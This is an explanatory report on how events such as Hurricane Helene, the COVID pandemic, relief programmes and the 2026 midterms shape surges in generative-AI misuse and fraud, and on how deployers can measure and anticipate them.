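# Event-driven surges in generative AI misuse and how deployers can anticipate them

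## How events can lead to misuse, and what a deployer can see of it

Some people use generative AI models to make text, images, audio and video for scams, forgeries or covert propaganda. Much of this misuse is based on the news. People generate pictures of nonexistent victims after hurricanes, and invent supporters to comment on social media around elections. A *deployer* is a company that offers a generative model to users, whether or not it trained the model. A *trigger* is an outside event, or a change in a product, after which a deployer would expect misuse to rise or change its subject. Some triggers give a deployer more warning than others, and how much it can observe afterwards depends on which part of the misuse passes through its own systems.

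Hurricane Helene hit Florida on 26 September 2024 and killed at least 250 people in the United States. Within days, a picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, was circulating as a photograph of a survivor. The earliest copy fact-checkers found was posted on X on 1 October, according to VERIFY's *Viral images of a crying girl clutching a puppy during Hurricane Helene*. The girl looks much the same in several versions of the picture, but the dogs, boats and life jackets differ. Huo (2024) reported in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* that some of the posts drew millions of views, and that many of those who reacted were Republicans angry at the Biden administration's disaster response.

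Who made the picture remains unclear. VERIFY could not establish whether the X user had created it, while Check Your Fact's *Viral X Photo Showing A Young Girl Escaping Flood Water Is AI-Generated* (2024) repeats a claim that it started on patriots.win, a pro-Trump message board. The tool used to make it is also unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 817*, the entry for the storm in a public catalogue of AI harms, lists only "image generation technology developers".

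The maker of an image generator could have known a great deal about the storm that week. *Hurricane Helene* (Hagen, Cangialosi and colleagues, 2025), the National Hurricane Center's official account, records that forecasters predicted a major hurricane on 23 September, before the system was a tropical cyclone. A hurricane watch covered the landfall area the next morning, 57 hours before the first tropical-storm-force winds. On 25 September, two days before the flash floods in the southern Appalachians, forecasters raised the excessive-rainfall outlook to "High". The earliest known copy of the picture dates from eight days after the first prediction of a major hurricane, so anyone reading the public forecasts could have guessed in advance that floods and rescues would be the subject. A partisan use was also likely, because the presidential election was five weeks away.

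The company could have known very little from the request itself. The prompt has never been made public, but it need not have mentioned a hurricane or a politician, or hinted at deceit. A crying child in a boat with a puppy would suit a picture book. The false claim came with the captions. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* reports that one columnist posted the image with the words "Our government has failed us again", and another user wrote that the federal disaster agency had spent its money on migrants. The company saw neither caption unless it also ran the social network. Once the picture had spread, the company could have searched its logs for a match, if it kept them, but people had already seen the picture by then.

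### The steps from event to misuse

An event first draws people's attention. A *lure* is the story a scam uses to win a victim's attention or trust, and a lure about a flood reaches people who are already upset by the flood and looking for news of it. Huo notes that striking pictures can stir emotion before viewers have time to think about what they are seeing. But some people who share such material have not been fooled. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, kept the picture up after others had pointed out its origin and wrote that "honestly, it doesn't matter" where it came from. Sharers like Kremer used the event to make a political point, and they had no false belief about the picture for a correction to change.

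During a crisis, reliable information arrives more slowly than people want it. In *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026), the emergency-management professor Amber Silver says that victims of extreme weather need facts urgently and have almost no way to get them. Fabricated material can fill this gap quickly. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-generated videos of giant waves filling social media feeds within minutes of the Pacific tsunami alerts on 29 July 2025. It also cites research in which viral posts collected half of their engagement in under two hours, sooner than most fact-checks appear. The gap can last for weeks. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, *Es falsa la imagen de un bebé rescatado tras 12 días* (Colos, 2026) was still debunking in mid-July an AI-generated picture of a baby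 supposedly pulled from the rubble.

After a disaster, donors want to give and survivors apply for aid from agencies they have never dealt with, so a fraudster can pose as a charity or an aid agency. After Hurricane Helene, the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, warned donors that people were using AI to create fake storm-relief images, according to Audacy's *AI 'deepfakes' of Hurricane Helene victims circulate on social media*. The warning shows that the bureau saw a danger, but it doesn't include a count of victims.

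Events also change daily routines. Hagen and colleagues report that an estimated 7.4 million customers lost power during Helene, and the city of Asheville had no clean tap water for 53 days. People affected this way hear from insurers, contractors and relief workers they do not know, often on a borrowed phone or a weak connection. A stranger's message about a claim or a repair, which they would have ignored a month earlier, now looks normal. This step is plausible but harder to document than the others, because posts and prompts do not show the change in the victim's judgement.

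People can take the last step without any interest in the event itself. Beaty writes that the major social networks pay creators according to engagement and advertising revenue, and an event raises the engagement they can get. Huo describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found people in developing countries teaching others to make popular AI images for payments from Facebook that sometimes exceeded a typical local monthly income. The same incentive exists without a real event. Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) covers AI-generated warnings of storms that did not exist.

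All five steps are older than generative AI, and a scammer can still use a stolen photograph instead of a generated one. The models change the cost and speed of production. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024 and found that most involved easily accessible functions and little technical skill. Some of the newer uses did not clearly break the tools' terms of service, so a deployer whose safeguards look for violations may miss them.

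### How much notice a trigger gives

Scheduled triggers, such as elections and tax deadlines, are known months or years ahead. In November 2024 OpenAI disrupted an *influence operation* (a coordinated, deceptive effort to sway public opinion) aimed at Ghana's presidential election. Its operators mostly used the company's models to write comments on their own posts to simulate an audience, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). Although the election date was public, it was not public knowledge that this group would be active.

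Deployers can anticipate seasonal triggers, such as hurricanes and wildfires, in two stages. They know every spring that the Atlantic hurricane season is coming, and they learn of a particular storm some days ahead, as with Hurricane Helene.

Earthquakes and attacks are unscheduled, so a deployer learns of them when everyone else does. By 26 June 2026, for example, Navarro Sorolla was already sorting through AI-made scenes of the Venezuelan earthquakes, including collapsing buildings and recreated victims (*La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela*, 2026). A company can prepare for earthquakes in general, but it cannot add staff just before one happens.

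Governments create triggers for misuse when they hand out money or change the rules for getting it. In 2020, for example, the US Congress approved relief payments in late March, and the first deposits arrived about two weeks later. Scammers planning to pose as the tax authority had the same short time to prepare as the people trying to stop them.

A deployer can also create the trigger itself. A company that adds voice cloning or editing of uploaded photos to its product makes new kinds of misuse possible on the day of release. Because the company chooses that day, it can delay the release until the safeguards are ready.

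Real events often belong to more than one type. Hurricane Helene was a seasonal trigger that struck during an election campaign, a scheduled one, and much of the false material about the storm concerned the election. A deployer with separate plans for storms and elections could have filed the image of the girl with the puppy under either plan or left it out of both.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

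"AI misuse after a disaster" covers at least four things that can be counted, and different people are able to count different ones. News coverage tends to treat them as one thing that goes up or down.

| Quantity | Who can measure it | In the case of the girl with the puppy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to use a model for prohibited ends | Nobody in full; each deployer for its own service, where the intent is visible | Unknown |
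| Detected attempts | The deployer | No deployer named in the incident record |
| Published content | Social networks, fact-checkers, researchers | At least three versions, some posts with millions of views |
| Harm | Victims, banks, police, emergency services | Reports of confusion in the relief effort, no figure |

The first of these is *misuse demand*, the number of attempts at misuse, including those that fail or go undetected. Deployers most want to forecast this quantity, but it is the one they can least observe. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the model's developer has no log of what they do.

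A deployer mostly sees the middle of an operation. The Washington Times (2024) quoted OpenAI's Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman as saying they most often observed operators using the models after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts but before releasing finished products. The deployer sees little of what happens next. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI described accounts that had debugged code for a social media monitoring tool, and said it could not tell whether or where anyone had used the code.

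The number of attempts a deployer detects depends on how hard it looks. If a company assigns ten more reviewers to hurricane scams, it will find more of them, even if the number of attempts hasn't changed.

Published content can mislead deployers about the timing of misuse as well as its volume, because it can appear anywhere from hours to most of a year after it was generated. In September 2026 a TikTok account posted a video of the eye of Hurricane Polo, apparently filmed from an airliner. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Labeled Eye Of Hurricane Polo Is AI-Generated* (2026) traces it to an Instagram account that had posted it eleven months earlier, openly labelled as AI-generated. A deployer watching for a surge during Polo would not have found the original request, which was made long before the storm and was probably harmless. By contrast, OpenAI found Latin American news sites publishing anti-American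 articles on the same day that operators, probably in China, had generated them with ChatGPT.

AI-generated text is harder to count than AI-generated images. *CrisisFake* (2026) studies AI-text detection in disaster posts because systematic evidence that detectors work on them was lacking. Counts based on press reports are also likely to miss covert operations and cases with less noticeable harm, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge.

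View counts can be a poor measure of harm. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), which assesses 112 images and videos, includes a fake announcement that a Conservative MP was defecting to another party. It had only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions in parliament. AFP's *Fake news about quake victims gives Venezuelans false hope* (2026) describes how false reports of survivors gave people in the earthquake zone in Venezuela false hope, a harm that view counts don't measure.

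### How automated detection works

Deployers can't read every request, so they rely on a *classifier*, an automated system that scores each request or account by how likely it is to involve misuse. The deployer sets a *threshold*, and the system blocks or flags any request that scores above it, or sends it to a human reviewer.

Suppose a deployer receives 1,000 requests about a hurricane, and 10 of them are misuse. The *base rate*, the share of requests that are misuse, is 1%. A classifier flags 28 requests, of which 8 are misuse and 20 are legitimate. Its *recall*, the share of all misuse that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged requests that are misuse, is 8 out of 28, or about 29%. The 20 legitimate requests it flags are *false positives*, which might come from a teacher preparing a lesson on storm scams or a charity drafting a real appeal. Most of the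 flags are wrong even though the classifier flags only about 2% of legitimate requests, because legitimate requests are much more common than misuse. If the storm brings in thousands more ordinary questions and the amount of misuse stays the same, the base rate falls, and so does precision.

Reviewers can check precision fairly easily by going through the flagged requests. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on how many misuses the classifier missed, which a deployer can only estimate by having people read a sample of unflagged requests. An event can also change recall without anyone noticing. A classifier trained on last year's scams may miss those that use this year's relief fund, in which case the count of detected attempts falls while the actual number holds steady. Requests like the one that probably produced the image of the girl and the puppy will get past a classifier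 at almost any sensible threshold, because their wording doesn't reveal the misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) accordingly describes looking for patterns in an operator's behaviour rather than judging single exchanges.

### More misuse, a new subject, or a better view of it

Suppose a deployer's users make 100 scam attempts in a normal week, and it detects 40 of them. A hurricane strikes, and the following week 30 attempts concern hurricane relief. Total attempts may have risen to 130 because the storm attracted new offenders or gave existing ones more opportunities. The total may also have stayed at 100 because existing offenders rewrote their messages around the storm, a pattern called *lure substitution*. In a third case, attempts also stay at 100, but detections rise from 40 to 60 because reviewers are searching for the word "hurricane". Headlines would describe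 all three cases as a wave of hurricane scams.

A rise in misuse attempts, a change in their subject and a change in their visibility call for different responses. More attempts require more capacity. A change of subject requires new examples for the classifier and a briefing for reviewers, but no extra staff. If only the visibility has changed, tightening the safeguards would burden legitimate users without any new threat to justify it.

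The Helene pictures fit more than one of these accounts. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes the girl with the puppy as exactly the type of image that had been going viral on Facebook for a year, which suggests that people already producing such images had moved to a new subject. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher whom Huo interviewed, compared sharing the images to fandom, an easy and entertaining way to show support for a candidate. Some of those supporters may never have posted a fabricated picture before, in which case the storm would have added to total misuse. Counting hurricane images cannot show whether total misuse rose, because their number was bound to rise from almost nothing. That requires comparing all misuse before and after the event, on every subject, with the same effort put into finding it.

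## Whether disasters and epidemics increase fraud or change its subject

In early 2020 Microsoft could roughly compare COVID-themed attacks with attacks overall, because its security products detect attacks on every subject, on computers and in email, accounts and apps. COVID-themed attacks were scarce at the start of February, but they rose elevenfold in the week after the World Health Organization named the disease on 11 February. They peaked worldwide in the first two weeks of March, when many governments were starting to restrict travel, and by the end of that month they had reached every country. Yet they stayed under 2% of all the attacks the company saw each month, and worldwide detections of malware (malicious software) barely changed.

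Within each country, the themed attacks roughly followed the local news. In the United States they reached a first peak at the end of February, around the first confirmed death, and their highest point in mid-March, when the government announced an international travel ban. Attacks on British targets fell in late March and early April. They rose again when Boris Johnson, the prime minister, went into intensive care on 6 April, and kept rising until he left hospital on 12 April. They then held at about 3,500 a day until roughly the end of the month, when the government said infections had peaked. After that they dropped to around 2,000 a day. In South Korea the rise began in mid-February, as officials identified patients from the Shincheonji religious group, and was steeper than the world average.

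Some of these matches may be coincidence, since there was alarming news almost every day that spring. Attacks in South Korea also rose to a later peak around 23 May, while daily life was returning to normal, and Microsoft had no explanation.

The company concluded that known attackers had put a new story on malware and infrastructure they already had, at the expense of their other attacks. The better evidence for this lure substitution is that Microsoft recognised the attackers' tools. The flat total is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,500 of the 1,000,000 attacks in a normal month mention the disease, and that these themed attacks then rise elevenfold, to 16,500. If all 15,000 extra attacks are new, the total rises by 1.5%, to 1,015,000. If attackers rewrote 15,000 attacks they would have made anyway, the total doesn't rise at all. A monthly total that normally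 varies by a few percent would look flat in both cases, and the themed share would be just over 1.6% in both.

However, even if every themed attack was new, total attacks grew by at most about 2%.

These figures, like most of the evidence on fraud after disasters, predate the wide use of generative AI. They show how fraudsters respond to events, but a deployer can only infer from them what fraudsters will ask a model to do. They also leave out frauds that don't need malware or phishing messages, such as phone calls from fake charities.

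### More victims without more phishing sites

*Scam Pandemic*, by Bitaab, Cho and colleagues, examined both the number of phishing attacks in the first months of 2020 and the number of people who fell for them. In phishing, criminals pose as a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. A financial company that phishers often impersonate let the researchers use its network monitor, which could detect many visits by victims to live phishing sites. The monitor recorded 2.2 times as many victims in March as in February, and 1.7 times as many in April. The ratios to January, when the company usually sees extra phishing after the holidays, are nearly the same.

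Over the same period, the number of phishing sites that people reported to two large clearing houses did not rise significantly. Pandemic lures can't explain the extra victims either, because only 0.51% of the phishing sites had any content about the disease. Most imitated the company, as earlier sites had. The researchers warn that other industries may have seen more pandemic lures.

Two explanations remain. Phishers may have sent more messages for each site, or people stuck at home and spending more time online may have clicked on more of them. Bitaab and colleagues favour the first explanation, because customers reported 2.6 times as many phishing emails in April as in February. But in March, when the number of victims more than doubled, those reports were only 6% above February's level. That is consistent with people having become easier to deceive, although slow reporting by customers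 would produce the same pattern. The difference matters to a deployer because, if the same messages fool more people, harm rises without any additional requests to a model.

The lures that did mention the pandemic appealed to both generosity and need. One site copied a real donation page for a "CDC Response to CoronaVirus" and stole visitors' passwords and card numbers. Others sold masks and gloves when large retailers had run out, or posed as the tax authority while Americans were waiting for relief payments.

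The change was more dramatic in registrations of web domains with pandemic-related names, which rose from an average of 155 a day before March to 7,453 a day in March and April, and totalled 467,323 over four months. Security certificates for such domains, which let a site offer an encrypted connection, also peaked in March. But only 1,047 of the domains, or 0.22%, appeared on phishing blacklists, and another 774 were on a list of known legitimate sites, which leaves more than 99% unclassified. The researchers believe that many of these hosted fake shops and other scams, but charities, health campaigns and speculators also register domains in a crisis. Registrations may be a useful early signal, but they can't measure how much fraud followed.

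### Which frauds grew during the lockdowns

Reports to the police give a clearer view of frauds that don't rely on phishing. *Empty Streets, Busy Internet* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) used monthly figures from Action Fraud, the UK's national reporting centre, from April 2017 to July 2020. Fraud reports go up and down in any year, so the study fitted a statistical model to the months up to March 2020 and forecast the range in which 95% of later counts should fall if nothing unusual happened.

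Total fraud broke through the top of the range in May and June and was back inside it in July. The total hid large differences between types:

| Type of fraud | Reports after the first lockdown began |
|---|---|
| Online shopping and auctions | Far above the forecast range in April and May, lower but still above it in June and July |
| Dating | A sharp rise, then a return to the earlier upward trend |
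| Tickets | Close to zero from April to July, well below the range |
| Doorstep sales and bogus tradesmen | A drop in April, within the range |

Ticket fraud mostly takes place online, so time spent on the internet can't be the whole explanation. Airports and cinemas had almost no customers, which left fraudsters with few people to sell fake tickets to. Kemp and colleagues also found that total fraud rose only among individual victims. Reports from organisations stayed within the expected range, except for those about online shopping.

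The UK went in and out of lockdown three times, which allowed a better test, because any extra fraud caused by restrictions should rise and fall with them. *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime* (Johnson and Nikolovska, 2022) found this pattern in Action Fraud reports from 2014 to August 2021. Online shopping fraud averaged 3,912 reports a month before the pandemic and 7,859 during it, and it tracked both online sales and how much people stayed at home. Doorstep fraud fell from 469 reports a month to 397 and moved in the opposite direction, rising when people went out again. Online shopping fraud was already increasing before 2020, so the pandemic did not cause all of the doubling. The link with people's movements held after the long-term trend was removed.

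*The impact of COVID-19 lockdown on fraud in the UK* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that overall recorded fraud rose by 28.5% after the lockdown began, while traditional property crime fell by 28.1%. Stricter rules were associated with larger rises in most online frauds, except those that depend on offline activities. The effect on traditional, offline fraud was mixed.

Researchers disagree about how long the increase lasted. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on the long-term trend, and fraud gradually fell back towards its earlier level as the restrictions ended. However, in *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high*, Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp (2021) found that online fraud and cybercrime in Northern Ireland were still above pre-pandemic levels in May 2021. They think the pandemic probably accelerated a rise that was already under way. Some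 habits, such as online shopping, outlasted the restrictions and would have continued to create opportunities for fraud.

These findings do not contradict Microsoft's figures, because Microsoft counted attacks that used malware and phishing messages. The frauds that grew most in the UK were false sales and false romances, which involve neither. Kemp and colleagues think it more likely that existing offenders, rather than new ones, committed more fraud for a few months, since the numbers soon fell back, but they did not test this. Deployers would still face a rise in misuse demand if the same offenders made more attempts.

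The results apply to events that change what a whole population does for weeks. Another epidemic with strict lockdowns might double online shopping fraud across a country, but a hurricane probably wouldn't, because it keeps people at home for only a few days and often cuts off their internet connection.

### Relief money as a trigger of its own

Relief money gives fraudsters something new to steal. The largest example is the US response to COVID-19, in which 48 federal agencies distributed $4.5 trillion. Officials relaxed some of the usual checks and often let applicants vouch for themselves, according to *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

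GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. The Small Business Administration's inspector general counted 4.5 million potentially fraudulent loans and grants among the 22.1 million issued through the two main pandemic loan programmes for businesses (SBA OIG, 2023). They were worth over $200 billion, about 17% of the programmes' money.

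The agencies that ran these programmes dispute both figures. The Labor Department said the unemployment estimate "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and objected to the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). Axios' *Government watchdog estimates U.S. lost $200 billion to COVID fraud* (2023) reports that the Small Business Administration also rejected its inspector general's number. "Potentially fraudulent" is a looser standard than proven fraud, and GAO accepts that nobody will ever know the full extent. Even a small fraction of these estimates would amount to billions of dollars in losses.

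Lure substitution cannot explain much of this fraud. The Paycheck Protection Program, one of the two loan schemes, was a new target that Congress created in 2020. Some professional criminals presumably left other schemes to go after it, but many of the people involved had no apparent connection to organised crime. GAO calls them opportunists, meaning ordinarily honest people who exploit a sudden chance. By the end of 2024, courts had found at least 2,532 defendants guilty of fraud involving pandemic relief. Convictions may exaggerate the share of amateurs, because organised groups abroad are harder to prosecute than local business owners. Justice Department officials believe the foreign groups were probably stealing on a large scale too.

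The pattern was similar, on a smaller scale, after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. By February 2006 the federal disaster agency, FEMA, had made 2.6 million payments worth over $6 billion. GAO's *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita Disaster Relief* estimates that $600 million to $1.4 billion of this, or roughly 10% to 23%, was improper or potentially fraudulent. GAO blamed flaws in how FEMA registered applicants.

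The amount of relief fraud after an event therefore depends heavily on the programme's rules. The Small Business Administration later added controls to its pandemic programmes, and GAO estimates that these had saved more than $30 billion by the end of fiscal 2025. Deployers can read a programme's rules as soon as the government publishes them. A programme that pays quickly and lets applicants certify their own income is likely to attract more false applications than one that checks income against tax records. Deployers can also expect some of the false applicants to have no history of misuse.

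### Disaster complaints from Katrina to 2026

Official figures on storms and floods are much less complete. After Katrina the Justice Department set up a task force and a hotline, the National Center for Disaster Fraud. By September 2010 investigators had screened more than 39,000 tips and complaints about the 2005 hurricanes, and prosecutors had charged 1,360 people. Insurance Journal's *Justice Department Says Over 1,300 Charged With Katrina Fraud* (2010) reports that most of those charged had tried to obtain aid from FEMA or the American Red Cross. Relief money was therefore the main target in these cases as well, although prosecutors may have found this kind of fraud easier to prove than scams on homeowners.

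Later disasters produced far fewer complaints than Katrina, which accounted for more than 30,000 and was still prompting calls nine years later (Insurance Journal, 2014). By October 2016 the hotline had received over 68,000 complaints about more than 40 disasters, including 1,200 about that August's floods in Louisiana (Insurance Journal, 2016). Excluding Katrina, the average was roughly 1,000 per disaster. The total had passed 92,000 by January 2019, according to the Justice Department.

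The series then becomes unreliable and soon stops. The department closed the hotline on 31 March 2026, saying that partner agencies now had their own. Its press release, *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026), reports that the centre had processed more than a million complaints since 2005, but the department's web page *About The National Center for Disaster Fraud* gives a figure of over 220,000. The department may have counted different things, but neither page explains the gap. Both totals also include the pandemic, so they can't show whether fraud after storms has increased.

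Officials have issued many warnings about fraud in the 2026 season, but there are few figures on it. In July, FEMA told people in Michigan that fraud typically spikes after disasters (Symonds, 2026, *FEMA warns Michigan residents applying for disaster relief of scam risks*). After Hurricane Lowell in September, Hawaii's attorney general warned of false charities, crowdfunding campaigns, contractors and relief officials (Maui Now, 2026, *Department of the Attorney General warns public to be alert for scams*). The Hawaii warning described scams that officials expected and included no count of cases.

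Contractor fraud is the type of fraud most likely to actually increase after a storm, because damaged houses create new demand for repairs. *How to Protect Yourself From Disaster Scams* (Nolan and Gopal, 2026) describes fraud and misconduct by contractors as rampant after storms and fires. According to Denver7, the National Insurance Crime Bureau, a non-profit that tracks insurance fraud, says reports of contractor fraud rose 38% from 2023 to 2025. This national figure does not isolate the effect of storms. Measuring that effect would require comparing damaged areas with similar undamaged ones and accounting for the number of storms.

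### Why complaints can rise when fraud does not

Most of these figures count complaints, and an event can change the share of victims who complain. Suppose a scam has 10,000 victims every month and 5% of them report it, producing 500 complaints. After a hurricane, officials warn the public and advertise a hotline, and 8% now report it. Complaints rise by 60% to 800, although the number of victims has not changed. Closing a hotline can have the opposite effect.

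The share of fraud that reaches official records can be very small. US states identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments during the pandemic, about 4% to 5% of what GAO estimates they lost. When so much fraud goes unrecorded, a modest improvement in reporting or detection could look like a large increase in fraud.

Some researchers suspect that the COVID pandemic changed the reporting of fraud but not the risk of it. Johnson and Nikolovska discuss an American survey that asked people directly whether they had been victims of online crime. It found no difference before and after the pandemic began, and the researchers who ran it suggested this explanation. But their "pandemic" answers covered the twelve months up to April 2020, most of which came before the lockdowns, so the survey could easily have missed a rise.

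Better reporting also does not easily explain the UK figures. If people had simply become more willing to complain, reports of every kind of fraud should have risen, yet ticket fraud almost disappeared. *Show this thread* found that only 3.1% of 1,097 tweets about COVID fraud from UK law enforcement gave a number for reporting it, so police warnings did little to direct victims to a hotline. The American phishing figures don't depend on complaints, because the network monitor detected victims whether or not they reported anything, and most government warnings came after the peak in March. The growth during the pandemic was probably real, though its size is uncertain. The evidence for growth after storms relies much more on complaints and is therefore weaker.

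### Evidence that scammers use AI after disasters

The FBI counted AI-related fraud for the first time in its figures for 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints that year, of which 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. Reported losses in those complaints came to $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau thinks the numbers may be too low because they depend on victims noticing and mentioning that AI was involved.

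These figures do not show how much of the AI-related fraud used a disaster as its lure. The FBI's list of the ten costliest crimes of 2025 has no entry for charity or disaster fraud, and the tenth, credit card and cheque fraud, cost $282 million. But the list sorts crimes mainly by method, so it would not show whether scammers had switched from one lure to another. For example, if a scammer invites people to invest in rebuilding a flooded town, the loss may appear under investment fraud.

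There is little public evidence of AI-assisted charity, relief or insurance fraud after the disasters of 2025 and 2026. It consists mostly of warnings, such as one from the Better Business Bureau about fake storm-relief images after Hurricane Helene in 2024. Fact-checkers have documented in detail AI-made pictures of disasters, but the people who posted them usually wanted attention or to make a political point. The 38% rise in contractor fraud covers fraud by any means, including door-to-door roofing scams that have little need for a language model.

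The lack of cases doesn't show that scammers avoid AI, because people who give money to a fake charity seldom learn who wrote the appeal, let alone what software the writer used. A deployer might find such cases in its own logs, where it can see users drafting appeals, but it currently has no outside figure to compare its findings with.

### Which frauds to expect after an event

The evidence supports different expectations for different frauds, with varying confidence:

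| Fraud | What a deployer should expect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk phishing and malware | A new subject, with little change in the number of attempts | Good for the pandemic, from Microsoft |
| Online shopping and dating fraud | Growth while people are confined to their homes, then at least a partial decline | Good, from several UK studies |
| False claims for relief money | Growth when a programme opens, especially if checks are weak | Strong that it grows, disputed as to how much |
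| Contractor fraud after storms | Probably local growth | Weak, mostly complaints and warnings |
| False charities | A new subject, perhaps with some growth | Weak, mostly warnings and single cases |
| Ticket fraud | A fall if the event stops travel and entertainment | Good for the pandemic, from Kemp and colleagues |

A deployer that searches its logs for the name of an event will mostly find frauds that have changed their subject to match it, but frauds that become more common during the event may never mention it. During a lockdown, a fake seller still needs product descriptions and friendly replies to customers, and a romance scammer still needs affectionate messages. Someone applying for relief with an invented business might ask a model for payslips or a set of accounts. To notice this growth, the deployer has to track requests for forged documents and sales scams all year round.

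## Whether propaganda and fabricated media follow elections, attacks and wars

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many experts expected generative AI to disrupt them. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that the US presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes a prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

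Reviews of 2024 found much less than this. The best-known American case was a phone call to voters that January that imitated Joe Biden's voice. PolitiFact reported that a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, one about people eating pets and the other about federal relief after the hurricanes. If he is right, the picture of the girl with the puppy illustrated a story that was already spreading without AI.

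Before the British election of July 2024, TechInformed reported that the Alan Turing Institute had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023. Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the institute, estimated that AI tools produced about 4% to 5% of the disinformation in the European elections (Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). The institute's year-end 2024 review found too little evidence to show that AI content had measurably changed any result, but warned that such content was eroding trust in information generally (UKTN, 2024).

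These reviews mainly examined the effect on voters, not how many people tried to misuse a model. Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. If they are right, fakes would seldom change a result however many people made them, so an election result that fakes didn't change is weak evidence about how much misuse people attempted. The count of 19 elections is more useful to a deployer, but it presumably counts an election with one known fake the same as an election with hundreds.

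### AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American campaigns were using generative AI openly and on a much larger scale. The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. It published a first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated it in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October count. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds the share without a disclaimer, and *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election total.

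| Date in 2026 | AI-generated adverts found | Spending on them | Adverts that did not disclose AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | Over 70% |
| 12 November | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

The comparable sum for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

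Part of the growth in AI-generated adverts during 2026 follows the electoral calendar, because campaigns buy more adverts of every kind as a vote approaches. In late May, total advertising in races for Congress and governor was just under $2 billion, and AI-generated adverts made up about 1% of it. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that all political advertising had passed $7 billion by the end of October, when the AI share was about 2%. The two totals may not cover exactly the same races, but total spending grew roughly three and a half times while the AI share doubled. Together, these account for the sevenfold rise in spending on AI-generated adverts, from $19.7 million to $137 million.

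Some of the doubling may come from better searching. The project finds AI-generated adverts through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff, who had only just begun checking adverts in May, and it is sure that it misses many. The search behind the 2024 figure may have been even less thorough, since in May 2026 the project described its AI tracking as new. But weak searching is unlikely to explain most of the difference between $50,000 and $187 million. Both years had national elections, so something else must have caused the change, most obviously better tools and campaigns' greater willingness to use them.

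The spending figures are also a poor guide to how much campaigns used the models. Nearly all of the $187 million presumably bought airtime and online placement, and a company whose model made some of the 220 adverts might have received a few thousand requests for them over many months. These requests did not all come shortly before the vote. In February, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-generated adverts attacking a governor who had taken office the month before, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

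### Campaign adverts and deception

Many of these adverts are unlikely to deceive anyone. In Georgia, a candidate for governor used AI to show rivals in the Republican primary shooting wildly in the air and fighting with padded sticks, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Others are lifelike. A group called Citizens for Sanity showed James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, making statements about Jesus and feminism that he never made (PolitiFact). An advert in New York showed Governor Kathy Hochul telling Mayor Zohran Mamdani not to say "affordable". According to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026), the conversation never took place and the advert had no AI disclaimer. The name of Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, appeared in a corner of the screen, so an attentive viewer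 could tell who was behind the advert but might still believe the scene.

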